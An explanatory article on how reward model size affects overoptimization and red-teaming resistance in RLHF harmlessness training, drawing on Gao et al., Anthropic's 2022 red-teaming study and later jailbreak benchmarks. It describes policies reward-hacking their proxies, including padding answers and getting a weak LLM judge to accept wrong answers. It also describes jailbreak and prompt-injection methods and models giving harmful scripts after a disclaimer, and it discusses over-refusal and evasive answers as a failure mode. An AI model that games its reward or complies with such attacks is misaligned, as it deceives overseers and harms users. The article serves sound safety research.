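# Reward model size and resistance to overoptimization in harmlessness training

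## How a reward model trains a language model to be harmless

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. This objective does not favor refusing to help with a crime over giving instructions for it. Harmlessness training is meant to add that preference, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

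Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* and the network that scores its responses the *reward model*. Anthropic, which ran some of the main experiments on this subject, called the reward model a preference model in its 2022 papers. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so with enough training against it, the policy drifts toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

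### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model learns from choices between two responses to the same prompt. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says it has to do with light and the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first. The annotator can be a person or another language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward learned from an AI annotator inherits that annotator's blind spots.

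For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected their comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. They then fit the network so that differences between these numbers predict people's choices. The link between the two is a logistic formula:

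P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a general model of paired comparisons. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is good.

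For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty. The trained model can then score millions of new responses without asking annotators.

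### Optimizing the policy against the score

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy with a reward model. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished response, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. These steps then repeat. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

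Most versions also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy:

total reward = reward model score − λ × KL

KL, which the next part defines, measures how far the policy has moved, and λ sets how large the penalty is for a given KL. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to the kind that the reward model saw during its own training. The second reason matters more for overoptimization, since the reward model has to extrapolate to score unfamiliar kinds of response. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so a KL of 100 lowers the reward by 0.1 points, and they suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

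In the summarization study, the policy and the reward model were always the same size, so comparing a large system with a small one changes the size of both models at once.

The other common method is *best-of-n*, also known as rejection sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the policy, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer by n. Bai and colleagues used best-of-n, mostly with n = 16, to produce better responses for crowdworkers to compare.

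### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

Experiments on overoptimization need a measure of optimization pressure, which is how hard training has pushed the policy toward a high score. Researchers usually use the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and the starting policy. To estimate it, they sample many responses from the trained policy. For each response, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it is measured in nats. One nat means that the trained policy's responses are, on geometric average, e (about 2.7) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting policy.

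OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple example of KL divergence. Suppose a system samples from the starting policy until a response falls inside a chosen set. If 1% of the starting policy's responses are in that set, the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The rarer these responses are under the starting policy, the larger the divergence.

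For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence directly:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues stated in a footnote that best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n from the starting policy. To derive this, we can rank every response the starting policy could write by its score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes a response at position u more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, log n + (n−1) × (average of log u). The average of log u among those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

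The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or 1.84 nats. With n = 64, it is 4.1589 − 0.9844, or 3.17 nats. Four times as many samples add only 1.34 nats, and OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000. Best-of-n therefore suits light optimization, and heavier optimization is generally done with reinforcement learning.

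*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in n tries, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if a policy has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, best-of-n can never produce a KL divergence above log 2 (0.69 nats), yet the formula keeps growing with n. The error should be negligible for long free-form answers, but it might not be for a policy that answers every dangerous request with the same stock sentence.

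Many papers plot results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The two worked values correspond to d = 1.35 and d = 1.78. The measure works well within one method, but neither KL nor d is a safe way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL without improving the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior a great deal.

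### When the score and the truth part ways

Suppose the longer of two answers usually won in the comparison data because it usually contained more information. A reward model trained on those comparisons will give longer answers higher scores. Early in training this does no harm, because the policy writes fuller answers, and both the scores and people's opinions of the answers improve. As training continues, the answers get still longer, but the added sentences are padding. The reward model's score keeps rising, while a person reading the answers would say they are getting worse.

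Gao and colleagues use this case as an illustration and report seeing policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. The *proxy reward* is the score that the policy is trained to raise. The *gold reward* is the standard treated as the truth, either people's actual judgment or a stand-in for it. *Overoptimization* is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop raising the gold reward, and the *peak* is the highest gold reward reached before the decline. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy by exploiting its errors instead of doing what the developers wanted. Wang and colleagues say that its most common form is exploiting surface features such as wordiness.

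Length is easy for a policy to exploit because people tend to prefer longer answers, up to a point. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers leaned toward longer summaries of Reddit posts, and the policies' summaries grew until they reached the maximum length allowed. Developers have since tried to remove this bias by curating the comparison data, with mixed success. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), several newer reward models have the opposite bias and can prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one.

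Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward on both training prompts and new ones, but the proxy reward is a flawed measure of harmlessness.

Gao and colleagues separate several mechanisms, two of which help explain why the gold reward falls instead of just leveling off. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random error, then picking responses with a high proxy partly means picking lucky errors. When quality and error both follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. Noise of this kind therefore slows the rise in the gold reward but never reverses it. For the gold reward to fall, the policy has to reach responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a feature that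 used to go along with quality no longer does. The padded answer is an example. Gao and colleagues expect this second mechanism to be the main cause of the decline.

### Why experiments use a gold model

To find the peak, a researcher has to know the gold reward at many points during training. Asking people each time is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues explain that estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, that the differences being measured are often small, and that fitting a curve requires many measurements.

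*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaces human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons. The researchers treat the scores of this *gold model* as the truth. They use it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scores higher as the winner, and then train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The policy optimizes against a proxy alone, and the researchers can score the results with the gold model as often as they like.

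An experiment that defines the gold model as the truth is more precise, but it cannot detect a further source of overoptimization in real systems. Labelers sometimes choose a response that only looks right, so their labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the setup to carry over to real training. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy could exploit both, and the gold reward would not reveal the problem.

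Bai and colleagues checked for overoptimization without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized the policy against the first and scored it with the second. A widening gap between the two scores is a sign of overoptimization, though here too both models may miss the same flaws.

### What harmlessness training adds

Training for harmlessness works the same way but uses comparisons from a different source. Some crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for ordinary help, while others did *red-teaming*, deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Red-teamers might ask for help planning a bank robbery, or try to provoke toxic language. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the *more* harmful one, so training treats the other response as preferred. Bai and colleagues did not define harm, leaving workers to rely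 on their own intuitions.

Workers picked the worse response so that they could lead a conversation as far into bad behavior as possible. As a result, the comparisons contain a lot of evidence about what a model should avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like.

The developers then mixed these comparisons with the ones about helpfulness, because the two goals conflict. A reward model trained on red-teaming alone would likely score refusals highly whatever the request, and a policy optimized against it could end up declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as *over-refusal*. If the reward model were trained only on helpfulness, it might give high marks to a clear, well-organized plan for the robbery. A single reward model trained on both has to learn to tell from the prompt which standard applies.

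Anthropic's core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming. Developers can also shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness through the mix of prompts they choose for reinforcement learning.

Larger language models trained this way were harder to red-team, and other experiments show that policies exploit larger reward models less. It is unclear whether the larger reward models produced the gain in harmlessness, whether the larger policies were better to begin with, or whether harmlessness is so easy to optimize that neither model's size matters much.

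## The finding to be explained: RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew

Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its language models in conversation and compared how well models of different sizes resisted these attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 billion to 13 billion to 52 billion parameters. Models trained without reinforcement learning showed no such trend.

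### How the crowdworkers attacked the models

The researchers collected 38,961 attacks from workers, most of whom came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each attack, a worker held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The worker picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. The researchers assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they faced.

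Four types of model powered the assistant, each in all three sizes. The *plain* model was a language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, enough to make it reply like a chatbot. The *prompted* model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The *rejection sampling* model was the prompted model with best-of-16, except that the worker saw the best two responses. The *reinforcement learning* model was the prompted model after training against a reward model.

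| Model type | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat, at a high level |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Rose to match rejection sampling at 52B |

The 52B prompted model received far more attacks than the others because the researchers used those conversations to train their reward models. They fine-tuned reward models with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters on the same red-teaming comparisons.

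### What rose with size and what stayed flat

The *harmlessness score* in the table's last column comes from a reward model. The researchers scored every response in a conversation, given everything that came before it, and kept the lowest score for that conversation, so the measure reflects the assistant's worst response. They then averaged these scores over all the attacks on each model.

By this measure, the reinforcement learning models improved clearly with size, but the plain, prompted and rejection sampling models did not. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, though the reinforcement learning model scored about the same at 52B. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection sampling models' answers were often harmless only because they were evasive.

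The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, and at 52B the plain model scored as slightly less harmful. This surprised the researchers because Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts had found that prompting with sample conversations made models less toxic, especially at 52B. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that a fixed list is easier to withstand than a person who adapts the attack over several turns.

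Averages also hide some failures. Both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning left a tail of conversations with very low scores, even at 52B.

### Three weaknesses in the design

Each policy was paired with a reward model of its own size, as in OpenAI's summarization study, so the effects of policy size and reward model size cannot be separated in the data. Ganguli and colleagues call this pairing arbitrary in a footnote and mention that a 2.7B prompted model could be paired with a 52B reward model, but they did not test that combination.

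The harmlessness score has a different problem. It came from the same kind of reward model that the researchers used in training, so it is closer to a proxy reward than to a gold reward. A policy that had learned to exploit its reward model's errors would get a high score from that model, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons would probably share some of those errors. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they explicitly trained the reinforcement learning models to do well on this measure. The plain and prompted models were not trained this way, so the gap between the two groups probably overstates the real difference in behavior.

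The workers' ratings of success are the closest thing in the experiment to a gold reward, and they showed no clear trend with size for any model type. They did show that rejection sampling was hard to attack, so they were sensitive enough to detect a large difference.

People disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, though they agreed more than chance would predict. The researchers took 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B reinforcement learning model, and asked three reviewers to rate each one on the same scale the attackers had used. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.32 across the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a rating of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was at most 0.55.

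Disagreement affects a single rating much more than an average of thousands, though. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 have a standard deviation of at most 2, and workers attacked each reinforcement learning model at least 2,292 times. If those attacks were independent, the average rating would have a standard error of at most about 0.04 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the attacks were not fully independent: about 50 workers produced some 80% of them. Even so, a steep fall in success between 2.7B and 52B should have been visible, although a modest one could have gone unnoticed, particularly if workers judged success by how hard they had to try.

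Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the mix of attackers had produced their main results. The results held in a statistical model that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the plan the worker wrote beforehand, and the platform the worker came from.

Anthropic's own staff also found that the reinforcement learning model would behave badly if they asked it to play a malevolent character, such as a 4chan user. The crowdworkers' dataset did not contain attacks of this type, so the finding that RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew applies only to attacks that crowdworkers thought of in 2022.

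### What researchers have found since

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results on whether safety problems grow or shrink with model size and sorts them by type of risk. Results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, appear in the improving, worsening and mixed columns. The improving column includes Anthropic's 2022 finding and evidence that larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. The worsening column includes many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. Larger models need fewer of these examples before they comply too. The mixed column includes the flat trends for Anthropic's untrained models and a finding of no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B. Canale notes that most comparisons in the table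 involve only two to five model sizes.

The 7B to 70B result comes from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which presented it as a revision of Ganguli and colleagues' finding. Mazeika and colleagues built a standard set of 510 harmful behaviors and ran automated attacks on 33 language models. They measured the *attack success rate*, the percentage of attacks that get the model to attempt the harmful behavior, even if it does so badly. Counting bad attempts matters when comparing models of different sizes, because otherwise a small model could look safe just by being incompetent.

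Across six families and four attack methods, the success rate barely changed with model size within a family but varied widely between families. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. The one exception they found was that attempts to extract copyrighted text succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because small models cannot reproduce the text. Success in this category is judged by whether the copyrighted text appears in the output, so it depends on the model's ability as well as its willingness.

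HarmBench is better evidence about size in general than the 2022 experiment, because it covers more models and more kinds of attack, and its classifier was not used to train the models it evaluated. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by policy size alone, which does not show whether the reward models used to train them also grew.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, described the 2022 correlation as weak and noted that three sizes are too few to establish a trend. They first tested models without safety training. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters to classify text, then searched automatically for short strings of tokens that would make the classifier give the wrong answer. On movie reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time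 and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

One of these tasks is close to a reward model's job. Howe and colleagues turned Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons into a classification task and found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were somewhat harder to fool. They saw no obvious benefit from size on the matching helpfulness task. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, since a policy in training does not search for nonsense strings.

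The pattern was clearer for models that had gone through safety training. Attacks on the Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models succeeded less often at each step up in size from 0.5B to 14B. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack, so small models' compliance without an attack does not explain the trend. They attribute it to safety training, because in their other experiments larger models learned more from each example of an attack.

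That explanation fits Anthropic's result well, but it has not held up in every test. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Instruct at 0.5B, 3B and 7B and found that larger models took more computation to attack but did not show an equivalent gain in robustness. The benefit of size also varied with the type of attack. In Google's Gemma-3 family, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite of Anthropic's trend, with unsafe answer rates of 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The larger models often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. Asked how to manipulate a teammate into taking the blame for a mistake, the 1B model refused, while the 27B model gave a disclaimer followed by scripts to use.

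Comparisons across model families tend to show larger models resisting attacks slightly better, but the difference is too small to rely on. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against the 7B Mistral model and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model less than half its size.

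Developers of the most advanced models often don't publish parameter counts, so studies of those models usually compare robustness with scores on tests of general ability. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material the models would read, such as emails or web pages. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant.

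*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, found little or no consistent link between capability and robustness. Using that competition's data, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated an R² of 0.097 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models. Squaring Dziemian and colleagues' correlation gives nearly the same figure for their competition, 0.096. AISI attributes most of the remaining variation to how much effort and money a company put into its defenses.

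Within one developer's range, robustness can follow capability much more closely. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the least capable, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable. These models presumably share much of their training recipe, as the three sizes in the 2022 experiment did. The comparison has only three data points, however, and the attacks targeted AI agents rather than a chat assistant.

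*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) provides the strongest recent support for a trend. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as the attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, and found that the success rate depended on the gap in general ability between the two. It declined slowly as the target approached the strongest attacker's level, then dropped quickly once the target was ahead. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their ability, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety tuning.

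If human attackers follow the same curve, this mechanism should have contributed little in 2022. Anthropic's crowdworkers were well ahead of that period's 2.7B to 52B models in general ability, and the curve is nearly flat in that range. A narrowing gap in ability would also have made the plain and prompted models harder to attack as they grew.

### What each explanation predicts for the 2022 experiment

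There are three possible explanations for the rising score. Their predictions differ most for combinations of policy and reward model size that Anthropic did not try, such as a small policy with a large reward model.

One possible explanation is that larger reward models are more robust. Reinforcement learning strongly optimizes a policy for high scores, and a small reward model would have more errors for the policy to exploit. If so, the reinforcement learning models should become harder to red-team as they grow, while the plain and prompted models should not, since neither used a reward model. The data match both predictions. The rejection sampling results fit less well, because those models used the same three reward models and did not improve with size. The usual reply is that picking from 16 responses applies too little optimization pressure to expose a small reward model's weaknesses.

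The harmlessness score complicates this account because, if each reward model graded its own policy, exploitation at 2.7B would have looked like success. The explanation works better if a single large reward model graded every conversation, since it would have caught some of the errors that small policies learned to exploit. Even then, the 52B policy would have had a grader much like its own reward model. Ganguli and colleagues do not give the size of the reward model used for scoring. If the explanation is right, then in the missing combinations, a 2.7B policy trained against the 52B reward model should gain most of the improvement, and a 52B policy trained against the 2.7B reward model should lose it.

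The second possibility is that **larger policies are better**. The plain and prompted models did not improve with size, which is evidence against the simplest version, that bigger language models are more harmless before harmlessness training. It is more plausible that larger policies learn more from the same training, as Howe and colleagues suggest. This predicts all four patterns in the table. Rejection sampling never changes the policy, so a larger one has no opportunity to learn. If this explanation is right, a 52B policy should do nearly as well with a 2.7B reward model as with a 52B one.

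Canale's own experiments show that it can be hard to tell whether a model learns better or just starts out better. When Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B were trained to avoid false answers, larger ones needed far fewer examples to reach a fixed target. But before this training, the 72B model gave false answers 12% of the time, against 53% for the smallest, so it had much less to correct. When the target was instead to halve each model's own error rate, the advantage of larger models shrank considerably. They kept their advantage on a set of questions about risky dispositions, where the models had differed little before training.

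The last possibility is that **harmlessness is easy to maximize**, so neither policy size nor reward model size matters much. The best evidence is rejection sampling at 2.7B, where a small policy whose responses were chosen by a small reward model was already about as hard to attack as any 52B model. The 52B reinforcement learning model reached the same level but did not exceed it, which is what we would expect if both had hit a ceiling.

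This view doesn't easily explain the 2.7B and 13B reinforcement learning models. If a high score were so easy to get, they should have got one too. One possible explanation is that their training also rewarded helpfulness, and the smaller models sacrificed more harmlessness to get it. In that case, all combinations of policy and reward model should reach about the same score once training puts enough weight on harmlessness. A 2.7B policy trained on more red-teaming prompts should also catch up with rejection sampling without any increase in size.

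## The case that larger reward models allow more optimization

The main evidence that policies exploit small reward models more than large ones comes from Gao and colleagues, who varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the amount of training data fixed. Anthropic's red-teaming experiment changed the sizes of the policy and the reward model together.

### How the experiment worked

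Every run began with the same policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to imitate human-written answers. The 6B gold model had labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside 10,000 for testing and trained each proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. They left out two even smaller proxies that predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

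They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the average response scores one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters choosing among the policy's answers. Out of 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 30, it picked a sentence about stirring liquids, and the gold score fell to −0.15. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model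 scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the correct one, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Single questions are much noisier than the averages to which the researchers fitted their curves.

### Two laws for the gold reward

For best-of-n, the average gold reward R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both laws have a gain of αd minus a loss that grows faster than d, which is βd² for best-of-n and βd log d for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning loss grows more slowly, so reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence both to improve the policy and to make it worse.

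The researchers chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that worked best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning law can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives without this defect fitted or extrapolated worse.

For best-of-n, the constants α and β both varied smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every reward model across a thousandfold range of sizes, with only β falling as size grew.

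The best-of-n law also accurately predicted gold rewards that Gao and colleagues hadn't seen when they chose the formula. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. In terms of d, this is an extension from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the prediction is real but doesn't reach very far beyond the original data. The reinforcement learning law had a weaker test. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen such data when they chose the formula.

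For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the law that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

### What α and β might measure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Gao and colleagues matched the two constants to two of the ways this can happen, taken from an existing classification.

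They connect α with *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors. This slows the rise in the gold reward but doesn't reverse it. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. If it rose by 1.5 for each unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent gain would be noise. The paper's proof that such noise never lowers the gold reward covers errors that follow a bell curve or stay within narrow limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the result to any light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare. Selecting hard for a high proxy score then raises true quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, and so occasionally huge, a KL penalty is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

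"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects β with *extremal Goodhart*, the reward model's failure on unfamiliar responses that eventually makes the gold reward fall. β declines smoothly as reward models grow. On this interpretation, larger reward models extrapolate better and leave the policy fewer errors to exploit.

The match with β is more convincing than the match with α. Both halves of the experiment used the same proxy reward models, yet α changed with reward model size under best-of-n and hardly at all under reinforcement learning. If α measured how noisy a reward model is, it is hard to see why a 3M model and a 3B model would have nearly the same value under either method. The case for larger reward models doesn't depend on what α and β measure, because β fell as reward model size increased.

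Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the laws might not hold for systems that can, which is a reason not to extrapolate the curves to the strongest models of 2026.

### Getting more from the same pressure, and pushing further

The reinforcement learning law shows what a lower β is worth. The slope of d(α − β log d) is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at the peak d*, where

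log d* = α/β − 1

At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the height of the peak is βd*.

As an illustration with made-up values, let α be 1 for two reward models, and let β be 0.5 for the smaller and 0.4 for the larger. With the smaller model, gold reward peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats). With the larger, it peaks at 1.79, when d = 4.48 (20 nats), which is 0.43 higher.

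Most of the gain comes from better value at equal optimization pressure. At d = 2.72, where the smaller reward model peaks, the larger one already gives 1.63, which accounts for 0.27 of the gain. Optimizing further to the larger model's peak adds only 0.16, even though the policy's KL is nearly three times as large there.

A larger reward model is therefore exploited less and can also withstand more optimization, but these are separate effects. A developer who swaps in a larger reward model and changes nothing else gets only the first, because the second also requires more training. More training with the smaller reward model makes the result worse. At d = 4.48 it gives only 1.12, which is below its peak.

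The split depends on how much β falls. The table keeps β at 0.5 for the smaller reward model and varies it for the larger one, again with α = 1 and made-up values.

| β of the larger reward model | Peak at d | Peak height | Gain over β = 0.5 | Part from equal pressure | Part from pushing further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.39 | 1.53 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
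| 0.30 | 10.31 | 3.09 | 1.73 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

For small improvements, nearly all the gain comes at equal optimization pressure. Any curve is almost flat around its peak, so when the new peak is only slightly further out, moving there adds little. For large improvements, pushing further matters more, but the peak in the last row is at 106 nats, and Bai and colleagues report that their runs typically stayed below 100.

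A KL penalty can't substitute for a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given KL, so it worked like early stopping. It could prevent the decline in gold reward but not raise its peak. They caution that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Whether later experiments agree

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with openly available models. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. They flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate. Larger proxies again produced a higher gold reward at the end of optimization. Because the amount of optimization was fixed, this result doesn't separate how much larger proxies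 help at equal optimization pressure from how much more pressure they tolerate.

One study's main finding was that size is not the only protection against overoptimization. It trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized the policy against the lowest of the five scores. With a 44M proxy, best-of-12,500 sampling and noisy labels, ensemble methods like this raised the final gold reward by up to about 75%, and they still helped with a 1.3B proxy. A response that one copy scores too highly often doesn't get an inflated score from another, so at least some of the errors that policies exploit are specific to a single training run.

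Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each one. They trained such judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters, used them to train policies to write stories, and rated the stories with a 32B gold model. When the judges gave only a verdict, a 4B policy reached a higher gold rating with a larger judge, and the gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. This gives some support to the prediction that a 2.7B policy would have benefited from a 52B reward model, but the gold model came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges and may make the same errors.

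Size helped less consistently when the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. These judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet they usually trained worse policies. One 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, based on head-to-head comparisons, and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same judge before the judge had received any special training ended higher, at 542. A reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences on familiar text is evidently a poor guide to how much optimization it can take.

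Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on math word problems, where correctness can be checked without a gold reward model. The only reward was an LLM judge's opinion of whether a solution was correct, and the judge did not see the answer key. Wang measured how many more wrong answers the judge accepted after training, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For the 0.5B policy this was 0.98 with a 1.5B judge, 0.82 with a 3B judge and 0.37 with a 7B judge, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

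The policy's accuracy began at 33%. After 150 steps, it was 9% with the smallest of these judges, 25% with the middle one and still 33% with the largest. The 7B judge prevented the decline but produced no lasting improvement. The 1.5B policy didn't improve lastingly with its 7B judge either, although it gained about five percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This is the clearest case in which policies exploit a reward model less, but optimizing harder against it still isn't worthwhile.

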